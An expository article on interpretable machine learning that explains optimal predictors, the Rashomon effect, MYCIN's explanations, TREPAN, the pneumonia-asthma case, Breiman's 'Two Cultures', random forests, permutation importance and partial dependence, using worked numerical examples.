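# Interpretable machine learning: its goals, its definitions and what it means to understand a learned function

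## What a learned function is, and what there is to understand about it

Interpretable machine learning is a branch of computer science and statistics that tries to make functions learned from data understandable to people. Banks use such functions to predict who will repay a loan, hospitals use them to read scans, and biologists use them to predict the shapes of proteins. The most accurate ones are now too complex for anyone to read. Beisbart (2026) notes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that even computer scientists struggle to explain why a system produces a particular output. Beisbart treats AI both as something to know about and as a means of learning about other things. Interpretability research also has both interests. For example, a doctor may want to know how a model uses a patient's age, or may want to use the model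 to learn how age affects patients.

### Learning from examples

Most of the field deals with supervised learning, in which a computer works out a rule from examples that include the right answer. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, introduce it with a detector whose sensors record energy when a particle passes through. The physicists want to know whether the particle was an electron or a proton. Nobody can write down a formula for the readings that each kind of particle leaves, but a simulator can generate any number of examples, each labelled 0 for an electron or 1 for a proton. The sensor readings are the features, or inputs, usually written x. The label is the outcome, y.

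Training starts from a flexible family of functions, such as a neural network, whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It also needs a loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions, such as the squared error (y − f(x))². If the particle was a proton (y = 1) and the function returns 0.7, the loss is 0.09. The learning algorithm averages the loss over all the training examples and changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average. This procedure doesn't require any single parameter to have a meaning. The result is a fixed rule from inputs to an output, called the learned function or fitted model and written f̂ ("f-hat").

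A low loss on the training examples is little evidence that a function will predict new cases well, because a flexible enough function can memorise those examples. Statisticians call this overfitting. Analysts therefore hold back some examples, the test data, and use the average loss on them, the test error, to estimate how well the function will predict new cases. Duarte and colleagues warn against using the test data to make any decision about the model, since a model chosen for its score on a set of examples will look better on that set than it is. Analysts use a separate validation set for those decisions.

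### The world, the best possible prediction and the fitted model

Suppose an analyst had unlimited data and complete freedom in the choice of function. The function with the lowest possible expected loss is the optimal predictor, f*. For squared error it has a simple form:

f*(x) = E[y | x]

In words, f* returns the average outcome among all cases that share the inputs x. The optimal predictor depends on the loss, and so on someone's decision about which errors matter. With the absolute error |y − f(x)|, it returns the median outcome among those cases, and with a loss that only counts wrong classifications, it returns the most probable class.

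The fitted model f̂ is an estimate of f* from a finite number of examples. For squared error, the expected loss of f̂ on new cases with inputs x splits into two parts:

expected loss at x = Var(y | x) + (f̂(x) − f*(x))²

Var(y | x) is the scatter of outcomes among cases with identical inputs, and no function of x can remove it. The other term is the squared distance between the fitted model and the optimal predictor, f*. Test error estimates the average of this sum over the inputs as they occur in the data, so if one model has a lower expected loss than another, it is closer to f* on average. The analyst rarely knows how large the scatter is, and so can rank models without knowing how far the best one is from f*. Inputs that never occur contribute nothing to the average, however extreme the model's predictions for them are.

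The real relationship is the way inputs and outcome are connected in the world. Even f* can misdescribe it, because f* depends on the process that produced the data, including the accidents of that process. The detector is a mild example. Physicists often train on equal numbers of each particle, and Duarte and colleagues point out that the resulting probabilities depend on those proportions. Suppose a certain reading is nine times as common among protons as among electrons. With the balanced training data, the optimal predictor gives a probability of 0.9 that the particle is a proton. In a beam where one particle in a hundred is a proton, the correct probability for the same reading is about 0.08.

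Christoph Molnar retells a more troubling case from medicine in *Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter of his textbook on the field. Researchers had trained a model to predict which patients who came to hospital with pneumonia would die. In the fitted model, asthma lowered the risk, although doctors know that it raises it. Hospital staff had given asthma patients antibiotics earlier and more aggressively, and the model had no feature for what happened after admission. Asthma patients in the data really did die less often, so there was no statistical error to correct, and more records of the same kind would only have confirmed the pattern. Even a fitted model identical to f* would have had the same flaw, and it would have been dangerous to use for deciding which patients could safely go without urgent care.

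### What makes a predictor opaque

The researchers noticed the asthma pattern because they could read their model, which is not possible with many models. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an imaginary researcher, Laura, and real records of pupils in Portuguese schools. Laura wants to predict grades in mathematics, which run from 0 to 20. Her linear model uses only the grade in Portuguese and has two parameters, which anyone can understand. The first, 10.46, is the predicted mathematics grade for a pupil with an average grade in Portuguese. The second, 0.77, is how many points the prediction rises for each additional point in Portuguese.

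She then fits a three-layer neural network to all the available features, and the test error falls from 16.0 to 8.9, though some of that gain may well come from the extra features and not from the network. The model's parameters no longer correspond to anything about pupils. A large weight in the middle of the network may raise the prediction, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the other weights, so Laura would learn almost nothing from reading every number in the network.

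A model can be opaque for reasons other than complexity. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three kinds of opacity, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) lists as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. Cognitive mismatch is the problem with neural networks, because optimisation over very many dimensions fits poorly with reasoning on a human scale. Concealment can make even a simple model opaque, so if a lender keeps a three-line scoring formula secret, the applicant understands it no better than a neural network. The three kinds need different remedies. Secrecy is a policy choice, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that ordinary legal reform can undo it by requiring disclosure or giving auditors access. Publishing the code does little for people who cannot read code, and little for anyone if the model is complex enough.

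Whether a model is opaque therefore depends partly on who is looking. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) defines opacity as a property of the relation between a person and a system. This seems right, because the developer of a credit model may understand it well while the applicant sees only a refusal. The usual name for an opaque predictor, "black box", leaves out the person. Interpretability research has concentrated on complexity, the only kind of opacity that would remain if the model were disclosed and people were taught to program.

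### Two models that no test can separate

People can follow f̂ and still not know how the world works, and an invented example shows why.

A room has an electric heater with a dial and a display. Let x1 be the dial setting, x2 the number on the display, and y the rise in the room's temperature after an hour. The true relationship is y = 2·x1 plus noise from draughts and open doors. The display has no effect on the temperature, but it always shows the dial setting, so x2 equals x1 in every record. Two analysts fit models to the records. One gets Model A, which is 2·x1, and the other gets Model B, which is x1 + x2.

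| Dial (x1) | Display (x2) | Average real rise | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The models' predictions differ only in the last row, where the display has broken and shows 5 while the dial is at 3. The records contain no such case. A and B make the same predictions, and so the same errors, on every recorded case, and a million more records from a working heater would not distinguish them. Both are optimal predictors for these data, as is (2 − c)·x1 + c·x2 for any number c. For example, c = −10 gives 12·x1 − 10·x2, which predicts a colder room when the display shows a higher number and the dial stays the same, but has the same test error as the others.

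Both models are about as readable as a function can be, but a person who reads Model B correctly will still form a false belief about displays, so opacity is not the cause. *Comment on "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures"* (2021) makes the general point that people can wrongly read causes into any predictive model, simple or complex.

Real features seldom match perfectly, but many move closely together, and different models can then predict about equally well while using those features differently. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings of feature importance in 68% of them. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed could change which feature ranked first. They also gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking method can avoid this instability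 while staying faithful to each model and always putting one feature above the other. If two good models order a pair of features in opposite ways, such a ranking has to change when the model does. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable but produces ties. In the heater example, a tie between dial and display would be stable but wrong about what warms the room.

### Understanding the model, and understanding the world through it

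What an explanation of Model B should contain depends on the reader's purpose. If a thermostat uses Model B to control the heater, its owner ought to know that x2, the display reading, counts for half of every prediction, because a broken display will then cause the thermostat to make mistakes. A person who wants a warmer room ought to know that the display has no effect on the room's temperature, even though Model B gives the dial and display equal weight.

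Freiesleben and colleagues call these aims model audit and scientific inference. An auditor studies the model to learn about the model itself, for instance to find errors or check that it complies with the law, and has good reason to care about its behaviour on inputs that never occur in the data, such as a dial at 3 with a display at 5. A scientist studies the model to learn about the process that produced the data. Auditors are sceptical of the model and hold it to a standard they already have, while scientists trust it enough to learn from it, though they should do so only after several rounds of auditing.

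The right answer can depend on the aim, even when the model and data stay the same. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this with Shapley values, which use a method from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. Calculating them requires a rule for what the model would predict when only some of the features are known. One rule fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones, which breaks any link between them. The other fills them in with values that usually accompany the known ones.

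If the average setting is 1, the average prediction is 2. The prediction for the heater at (3, 3) is 6, so there is a difference of 4 to divide between the dial and the display. The rule that breaks the link gives the dial 4 and the display 0 for Model A, and gives each of them 2 for Model B, which accurately reflects each formula. The rule that keeps the link gives each of them 2 for both models, because either number determines the other in these data, so the display gets half the credit even in Model A, which never uses it.

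Chen and colleagues argued that the right rule depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation of the bank's own model, so they recommended the rule that breaks the link. They trained a model on records from a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by both rules, and set the highest-ranked features to their average values one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the rule that breaks the link. This test measured changes in the model's prediction, not whether such changes would make anyone more likely to repay. For a biologist looking for genes that govern the response to a drug, they preferred the rule that keeps the link. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop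 the rest. The rule that keeps the link recovered more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to genes the model had dropped.

"True to the data" is still a weaker standard than "true to the world". Chen and colleagues could count the correct genes only because they had generated the response themselves. In the heater example, the same rule attributes half the warmth to the display.

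Scientists who interpret a fitted model usually know that they are describing a model, but as Freiesleben and colleagues observe, they often imply that the effects they find also hold in reality. This inference assumes that the model approximates the real relationship, at least in the respect they are asking about. Much of the history of interpretable machine learning concerns when that assumption holds, though most of the formal work on it dates from 2019 or later. The assumption requires the fitted model to be close to the optimal predictor and the optimal predictor to reflect the real relationship. These requirements need different evidence, because test error bears only on the first.

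We can use Model B to predict how much the room warms on days when the display reads 3, and its answer of 6 is correct. But we can't use it to find out what would happen if only the display changed, and more records wouldn't help if the two numbers always agree in them. We would have to know how the heater works, or change the display ourselves and wait an hour.

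## Models built to be read, before 2001

Early research in artificial intelligence relied heavily on people's knowledge of how things work, which can correct a misleading pattern in records. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. It contained no learned function. Medical experts supplied the knowledge, and the group wrote it down as hundreds of if-then rules. Each rule included a number for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion.

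### What MYCIN could and could not explain

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, recounts that Edward Shortliffe added a command to display the LISP code of the rule the program was working on. The group realised that the display would also help doctors if it were in English, and wrote a translator. Doctors are morally and legally responsible for acting on advice, so they have to be able to check it. Randall Davis later replaced the command with two others, WHY and HOW.

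*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the program MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule that uses the answer. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient also did not catch it in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the enterobacteria. A second WHY displays the next rule up, which uses that category to identify the organism. HOW works in the other direction and shows where a condition came from. The oxygen condition came from another rule, and for the gram stain MYCIN prints "You said so". The program kept a record of every goal and every rule it tried, so these explanations were faithful, meaning they showed the rules that had produced the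 advice.

MYCIN could explain every step it took, but not why those steps made sense for a patient. Clancey discovered this by trying to teach medical students with its rules. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* examines at length a rule that forbids tetracycline for children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but this reason appeared nowhere in MYCIN. A student who knows only the rule can't judge when to break it, for example when a child is dying and no other drug works. The experts often struggled to justify the rules they followed. Some of the program's behaviour had no medical reason, because it tried the rules for a goal in the order someone had entered them.

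### Learning rules that people could read

By the 1980s, programs could learn such rules from examples. According to *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021), developers built the expert systems GASOIL and BMT with software derived from ID3, Ross Quinlan's algorithm for growing decision trees.

A decision tree is a series of questions about the features, in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. The algorithm tries every available question on the training examples and keeps the one whose answers best separate the classes. Suppose that 8 of 16 borrowers repaid their loans and 8 defaulted. ID3 measures how mixed a group is by its entropy, which for a share p of defaults is

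H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

The whole group has an entropy of 1, the maximum for two classes. Asking whether the borrower has a job might split it into one group with 7 repayments and 1 default, and another with 1 repayment and 7 defaults. Each has an entropy of about 0.54, so the question lowers the entropy by about 0.46. The algorithm then searches for the next question within each group.

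A small tree's predictions are easy to follow, but the features it leaves out are harder to interpret. If two features are correlated, the algorithm picks whichever separates the training examples slightly better and then gains little from adding the other, so a tree grown on the heater records might test only the display. This matters because, as *Understanding what machine learning produces* observes in its survey of trees and rules, many users care far more about the structure of their data than about predicting new cases.

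Some researchers required learned models to be readable. A finite set of examples fits an unlimited number of rules, so a learning program needs some basis for preferring one rule to another. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) credits Ryszard Michalski with making this point in 1983 and with observing that the usual basis is simplicity. In *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, Michalski (1983) also proposed a comprehensibility postulate, which requires a program's results to resemble, in meaning and structure, the descriptions a human expert might give of the same cases. A person should be able to take in the parts of a result one at a time and put them into ordinary language. Readable rules could also be accurate. In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) tested their program in three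 areas of medicine and found its rules as accurate as human experts.

A description can resemble an expert's without helping anyone. In 1988 Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, the strictest of which tests whether people benefit from what the program has learned. A program satisfies the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in symbols. The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach the result to people, who must then perform better than they would after studying the data alone. Michie also wrote of a "human window", which *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes as the class of programs with the right balance between what a person has to remember and what they have to work out. A huge lookup table gives a person too much to remember,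 and a very compact formula may leave them too much to work out.

Accuracy was much easier to measure than comprehension, and the definitions of machine learning that became standard in the 1990s mentioned only accuracy. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first documented test of Michie's highest criterion, the ultra-strong one. In the experiment, 22 students were given examples from an invented chemistry and asked to work out the rule behind them. Only 13 tried, and one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 on a comprehension test, and 5.24 after reading the rules that a learning program had found. The program had taught them something they had not found themselves. But because the chemistry was fictitious, the test measured only whether people could apply a rule. A program that learned a chance pattern in its data could also meet the criterion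 if it taught people to apply that pattern.

### Reading a regression coefficient

Statisticians had been interpreting fitted models for much longer, mostly through regression coefficients, a practice that Breiman attacked in 2001. A linear regression has the form

f̂(x) = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + …

The coefficient b1 is the difference between the predictions for two cases that are one unit apart in x1 and identical in every other feature. For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts usually use logistic regression, in which the sum gives the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)). One more unit of x1 then multiplies the predicted odds by e^b1. These interpretations follow from the formula alone, so they hold regardless of the quality of the data.

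For b1 to describe the population, the relationship must also be close to a straight line, and the slope for x1 must not depend on the other features. Otherwise, b1 blends several slopes into one number. There must also be cases in which x1 varies while the other features stay the same, which never happens with the heater's dial and display. Reading b1 as the effect of changing x1 further requires assuming that no unmeasured factor influences both x1 and the outcome, that the outcome does not influence x1, and that x1 does not influence any of the other features.

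A feature that is missing from the model can even reverse a coefficient's sign. Suppose that among otherwise similar pneumonia patients, the risk of death is

risk = a + c1·(asthma) + c2·(intensive care)

If the records don't include intensive care, the analyst can fit only asthma, and its coefficient will on average be

b1 = c1 + c2·d

where d is how much more often asthmatics receive intensive care. Say that asthma adds 5 percentage points to the risk, intensive care removes 12, and 90% of asthmatics receive it but only 10% of the others. Then b1 is 5 − 12 × 0.8, or −4.6. These figures are invented, but they show that −4.6 and +5 can both be correct. The first is the difference that asthma makes together with the care that hospitals give because of it, and the second is the difference it makes when the care is the same. The regression output is one number, with no indication of which question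 it answers.

### Extracting a tree from a neural network

By the 1990s neural networks were outperforming trees and rules on many tasks, but their parameters could not be read the way a tree or a rule can. Craven (1996) called the models they learn "notoriously difficult to understand" in a doctoral thesis on extracting readable models from trained networks. Earlier extraction methods often required a special kind of network, or treated each internal unit as an on-off switch and produced too many rules to understand. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any opaque classifier.

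TREPAN starts by running the training examples through the network and replacing their true labels with the network's outputs. From then on, the tree's target is the network. The algorithm grows the tree where it expects the largest gain in agreement, and ranks each unfinished branch by

(share of cases that reach the branch) × (1 − agreement with the network there)

A branch that 20% of cases reach, with 70% agreement, scores 0.06. It therefore comes before a branch that 5% of cases reach with 50% agreement, which scores 0.025.

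An ordinary tree algorithm chooses the question for each branch using only the training examples that reach it, and deep in the tree there may be very few. TREPAN creates additional cases by drawing a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the answers that lead to the branch, and then runs each new case through the network. In the experiments it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. The questions can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", so a single question can combine several conditions. A branch ends when nearly all the cases that reach it get the same output from the network, and the whole tree stops growing at a size the user sets, which was 15 questions in these experiments.

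Craven and Shavlik then used test data to measure the tree's accuracy and its fidelity, the percentage of cases on which the tree and the network agree. They compared the tree with one that C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, learned directly from the training data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
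| Gene promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5's tree had 155 questions, while TREPAN's had 10, with 36 conditions in total. Craven and Shavlik used these counts to measure comprehensibility and did not test the trees on readers, so they left Michie's question unanswered for their trees.

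The trees sometimes disagreed with the networks they were meant to explain, which limits what anyone can conclude from the trees. On the promoter task, the tree disagreed with the network in one case out of seven. It was still a good classifier, and it matched the correct answers slightly more often than it matched the network. Craven and Shavlik also hoped that readable trees would lead to scientific discoveries, but the tree approximates the network, which itself approximates the real relationship, so the tree's errors add to the network's.

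The invented cases also affect what a tree can reveal. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a dial at 3 with a display at 5. This helps in auditing a model, because a single query at (3, 5) separates Model A from Model B, which no heater record can do. The query provides no information about the heater, because its output is the model's prediction, not a measurement of the room.

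### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s a project involving several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reports accuracy as AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5. A neural network scored 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and led by about 0.02 on another.

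The project also tried a program that learned rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one of them was the pattern Molnar retells, that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

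The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern from the same records, although nobody measured this. They knew how to fix it, for example by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatics. But they worried about patterns they had not thought of. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care and appeared to be at low risk. They decided against using the network on patients and chose logistic regression, giving up some accuracy. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight, which they could set to zero or make positive.

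### The 2015 re-analysis

Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with a generalised additive model, a type of model that Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani had set out in a 1990 book. It replaces each straight line of a regression with a curve that the algorithm learns from the data:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + …

Each curve depends on one feature, so a person can plot it and see everything the feature contributes. Caruana and colleagues also added a few terms for pairs of features, which they displayed as heat maps.

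The data covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died, with 46 features for each. The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, random forests 0.846 and boosted trees 0.849. The additive model reached 0.854, or 0.857 with ten pairwise interactions. The differences are small and the comparison did not include a neural network, but on these data a readable model was at least as accurate as two opaque ones. Researchers have long disputed whether that holds in general.

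The values on the curves are log-odds, which the model adds together. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, and adding 1 raises the risk to about 23%. The curve for age is flat at −0.27 up to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. Ignoring the pair terms, an 86-year-old's odds of dying are therefore e^0.62, or almost 1.9, times those of a 45-year-old who is otherwise the same.

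Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. Researchers in the 1990s had found the dangerous asthma pattern in their readable model but missed the others because, as *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains, the rule-learning program had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease.

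Other curves often reflected medical practice where a reader might have expected physiology. Patients without a result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, had a lower risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 because staff had recorded every normal heart rate as 0, leaving no values in that range. The risk also jumped at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether the first jump reflected retirement and changes in health insurance, and whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but they could not rule out a quirk of the model. They warned against reading any curve as causal, since adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the other curves.

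Size also limited readability. In a second study, Caruana and colleagues predicted hospital readmission from 3,956 features, using a model with more than 4,000 terms. That was too many for anyone to study, so the researchers sorted the terms by their contribution to each patient's prediction and showed the six largest for each of three patients.

### Repairing a pattern that is true

Doctors can delete the asthma term from the additive model or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Neither change comes from the data. In the invented example above, deleting the term sets the coefficient to 0, even though asthma's effect is +5 when care is the same. Related features such as wheezing may also carry part of the pattern, and that part would stay in the model.

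The repaired model will probably score worse on the test data, because the asthmatics in it also received intensive care and survived. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that a model scores better on the test set when it predicts such patterns, and that whether the model is correct depends on its use. The original model is good for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care. But a doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic needs to know what would happen without that care.

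Observing the second case directly would mean sending asthmatics with pneumonia home and recording how many died. No hospital could ethically run this experiment, whereas anyone can change the heater's display and wait an hour. The researchers recognised the asthma pattern as dangerous because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. They had no such knowledge about the jump in risk at 67, and they could not tell from the curve alone whether to repair it.

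## Breiman's 2001 case for predicting first and asking afterwards

The researchers on the original pneumonia project gave up some accuracy for a model they could read. Leo Breiman, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that scientists should instead build the most accurate predictor they can, however complex, and then study it to learn about the process that produced the data. The paper is better known by its subtitle, "The Two Cultures". Xuming He and Jingshen Wang (2021), in *Comments on "Two Cultures"*, attribute its unusual influence to its bluntness and timing, since John Tukey had made a similar complaint about statistics some forty years earlier.

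Breiman had spent thirteen years as a consultant before he joined Berkeley in 1980. In one project, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to predict from a compound's mass spectrum whether the compound contained chlorine. A mass spectrum records the weights of the fragments that a molecule breaks into. Its length varies from compound to compound, so the standard statistical methods were hard to apply. Breiman instead used a decision tree that could choose among 1,500 yes-or-no questions suited to a spectrum of any length. It was 95% accurate, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. When he described the method to a friend who was a prominent statistician, the friend first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

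### Two goals and two cultures

Breiman pictured nature as a box that turns inputs x into outcomes y. An analyst may want to predict the outcomes of future inputs or to learn how nature connects the two. In what Breiman called the data modelling culture, the analyst pursues both goals by assuming what is inside the box, such as a linear formula plus random noise, and then estimating the formula's coefficients. In the algorithmic modelling culture, the analyst treats the inside as unknown and looks for any function that predicts new cases well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture.

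Breiman divides the two cultures too sharply. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) objects that he repeatedly conflates data models with simple parametric ones, and attributes much of the later progress in statistics to merging the cultures. The additive model from the pneumonia re-analysis, a sum of learned curves, is one such merger.

Breiman's main charge was that when people draw conclusions from a fitted data model, "The conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism." His example was a study of whether a university paid women less than men. A statistician fitted a linear regression of salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance, and the coefficient for gender was statistically significant. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. According to Breiman, nobody had asked whether the data could answer the question, or whether a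 linear formula described how the university set salaries.

Breiman thought analysts' methods for checking a model's form were too weak. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the data would be surprising if the model were true. He simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of curvature, and the standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Two statisticians can therefore fit different models to the same data, find that both pass, and reach different conclusions about nature.

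Breiman proposed to judge models by how well they predict held-out cases. A model imitates nature's box well if it gives similar outputs for the same inputs. This is a better check than a goodness-of-fit test, because test error shows which of two models is closer to the optimal predictor, f*. But the charge about mechanisms applies to every fitted model, including the complex ones he favoured, as the heater's Models A and B show.

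### Many models with the same error

Breiman named the Rashomon effect, the existence of many different models with about the same minimum error, after a Japanese film in which four people give very different accounts of one incident. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear regression that uses five of them. The number of possible choices is

30! / (5! × 25!) = 142,506

Usually, many of these regressions have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrated the problem with three equations that might be this close. They use 14 different variables, and only x8 appears twice, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. An analyst who published only one of the equations would be giving one of several incompatible accounts of which variables matter.

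The effect also occurs in decision trees and neural networks. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three inputs, starting from different random weights each time. The runs ended at 32 distinct minima with about equal test error. He reported that each minimum gave a different picture but not how much the networks' predictions differed, which matters because networks with different weights can compute the same function.

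Breiman used the Rashomon effect mainly to argue against data models, though his own examples show that trees and networks have the same problem. His remedy was to combine many models. He cited a study of toxic chemicals in which researchers averaged many logistic regressions, each using 4 of 15 variables. The average was more accurate and more stable than a single regression, but an average of many models is much harder to read.

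### Random forests and the Occam dilemma

Breiman's preferred method, the random forest, combines decision trees. For each tree, the algorithm draws a random sample of the training cases with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. It then grows the tree on that sample, considering only a few randomly chosen features at each branch. The two kinds of randomness make the trees differ, so they tend to make different mistakes. To classify a new case, the algorithm runs it through all the trees, perhaps 100 of them, and returns the class with the most votes.

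Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten datasets. These are five of the results:

| Task | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| DNA sequences | 6.2% | 3.9% |

Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, while forests got an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. To show how easily people read a tree, he described one grown from court records to study delays in criminal cases, which he presented to judges in Colorado. One branch separated District N, where cases took longer. Afterwards he heard a judge remark, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge had read the tree correctly but added his own explanation for the delays, which harder cases or fewer staff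 could also have caused.

Breiman called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better. He thought that simple, interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors. The table doesn't fully support this view, because the only trees in it come from one algorithm, which chooses its questions one at a time. A readable model of another kind might predict as well as a forest. On the diabetes data, even these trees differ from forests by only about one percentage point in accuracy.

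Bruce Hoadley, of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, offered a counterexample in his comment on Breiman's paper. The company used scorecards, which add up points for a borrower's characteristics, such as the number of recent late payments. Hoadley built a scorecard with 27 characteristics and 162 point values that slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights, which a colleague had fitted to the same data. Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception, but Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that such results are normal when outcomes are noisy.

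Breiman also thought it was wrong to pose a choice between accuracy and interpretability. Scientists want accurate information about how inputs and outcomes are related. They could get it by reading a simple model, but they could also fit an opaque predictor and then run experiments on it.

### Permutation importance

The first such experiment measures how much a model's accuracy depends on each feature. The analyst shuffles the values of one feature among the cases, leaves everything else in place, and sees how much the error grows. If π is a random reordering of the n cases and L is the loss, the permutation importance of feature j is

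(1/n)·Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f̂(xᵢ with its j-th value taken from case π(i))) − (1/n)·Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f̂(xᵢ))

The second term is the ordinary error. Breiman's *Random Forests*, also published in 2001, reported the increase in error as a percentage of it. A forest doesn't need separate test data for this, because each tree's random sample leaves out some of the training cases. After growing a tree, the algorithm shuffles the feature among the cases left out of its sample and runs them through the tree. It then adds up the trees' votes for each case and counts the mistakes.

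In the heater example, suppose the dial settings have a variance of 1, so the average squared difference between a setting and its shuffled replacement is 2. Model A, which is 2·x1, multiplies that squared difference by 4, so shuffling the dial raises its average squared error by 8, while shuffling the display changes nothing. For Model B, x1 + x2, shuffling either feature raises the error by 2, even though the real display has no effect on the heat.

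A feature can also have a high importance even if the analyst could do without it. Breiman considered two identical, useful features. A forest uses them about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by about the same amount. But once the analyst has one of them, adding the other does not improve the predictions. On the diabetes data, the second feature had the highest importance by a wide margin, followed by the eighth and sixth. A forest that used only the second had an error of 29.7%. Adding the eighth lowered this only to 29.4%, because it mostly repeated information in the second, while adding the sixth instead lowered it to 26.4%.

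### Partial dependence

Permutation importance gives the size of a model's reliance on a feature, but not its direction or shape. Jerome Friedman, a long-standing collaborator of Breiman's, supplied a method for that. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced it for large collections of trees but noted that it works for any opaque predictor. To find a pneumonia model's partial dependence on age at the value 50, the analyst sets every patient's age to 50, leaves the rest of each record unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. Doing the same for other ages gives a curve. For feature j and value v,

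PDⱼ(v) = (1/n)·Σᵢ f̂(xᵢ with its j-th value set to v)

In the heater example, the partial dependence curve for the display is flat for Model A and rises by 1 per unit for Model B. If a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, the curve has exactly the shape of that feature's contribution, so averaging loses nothing.

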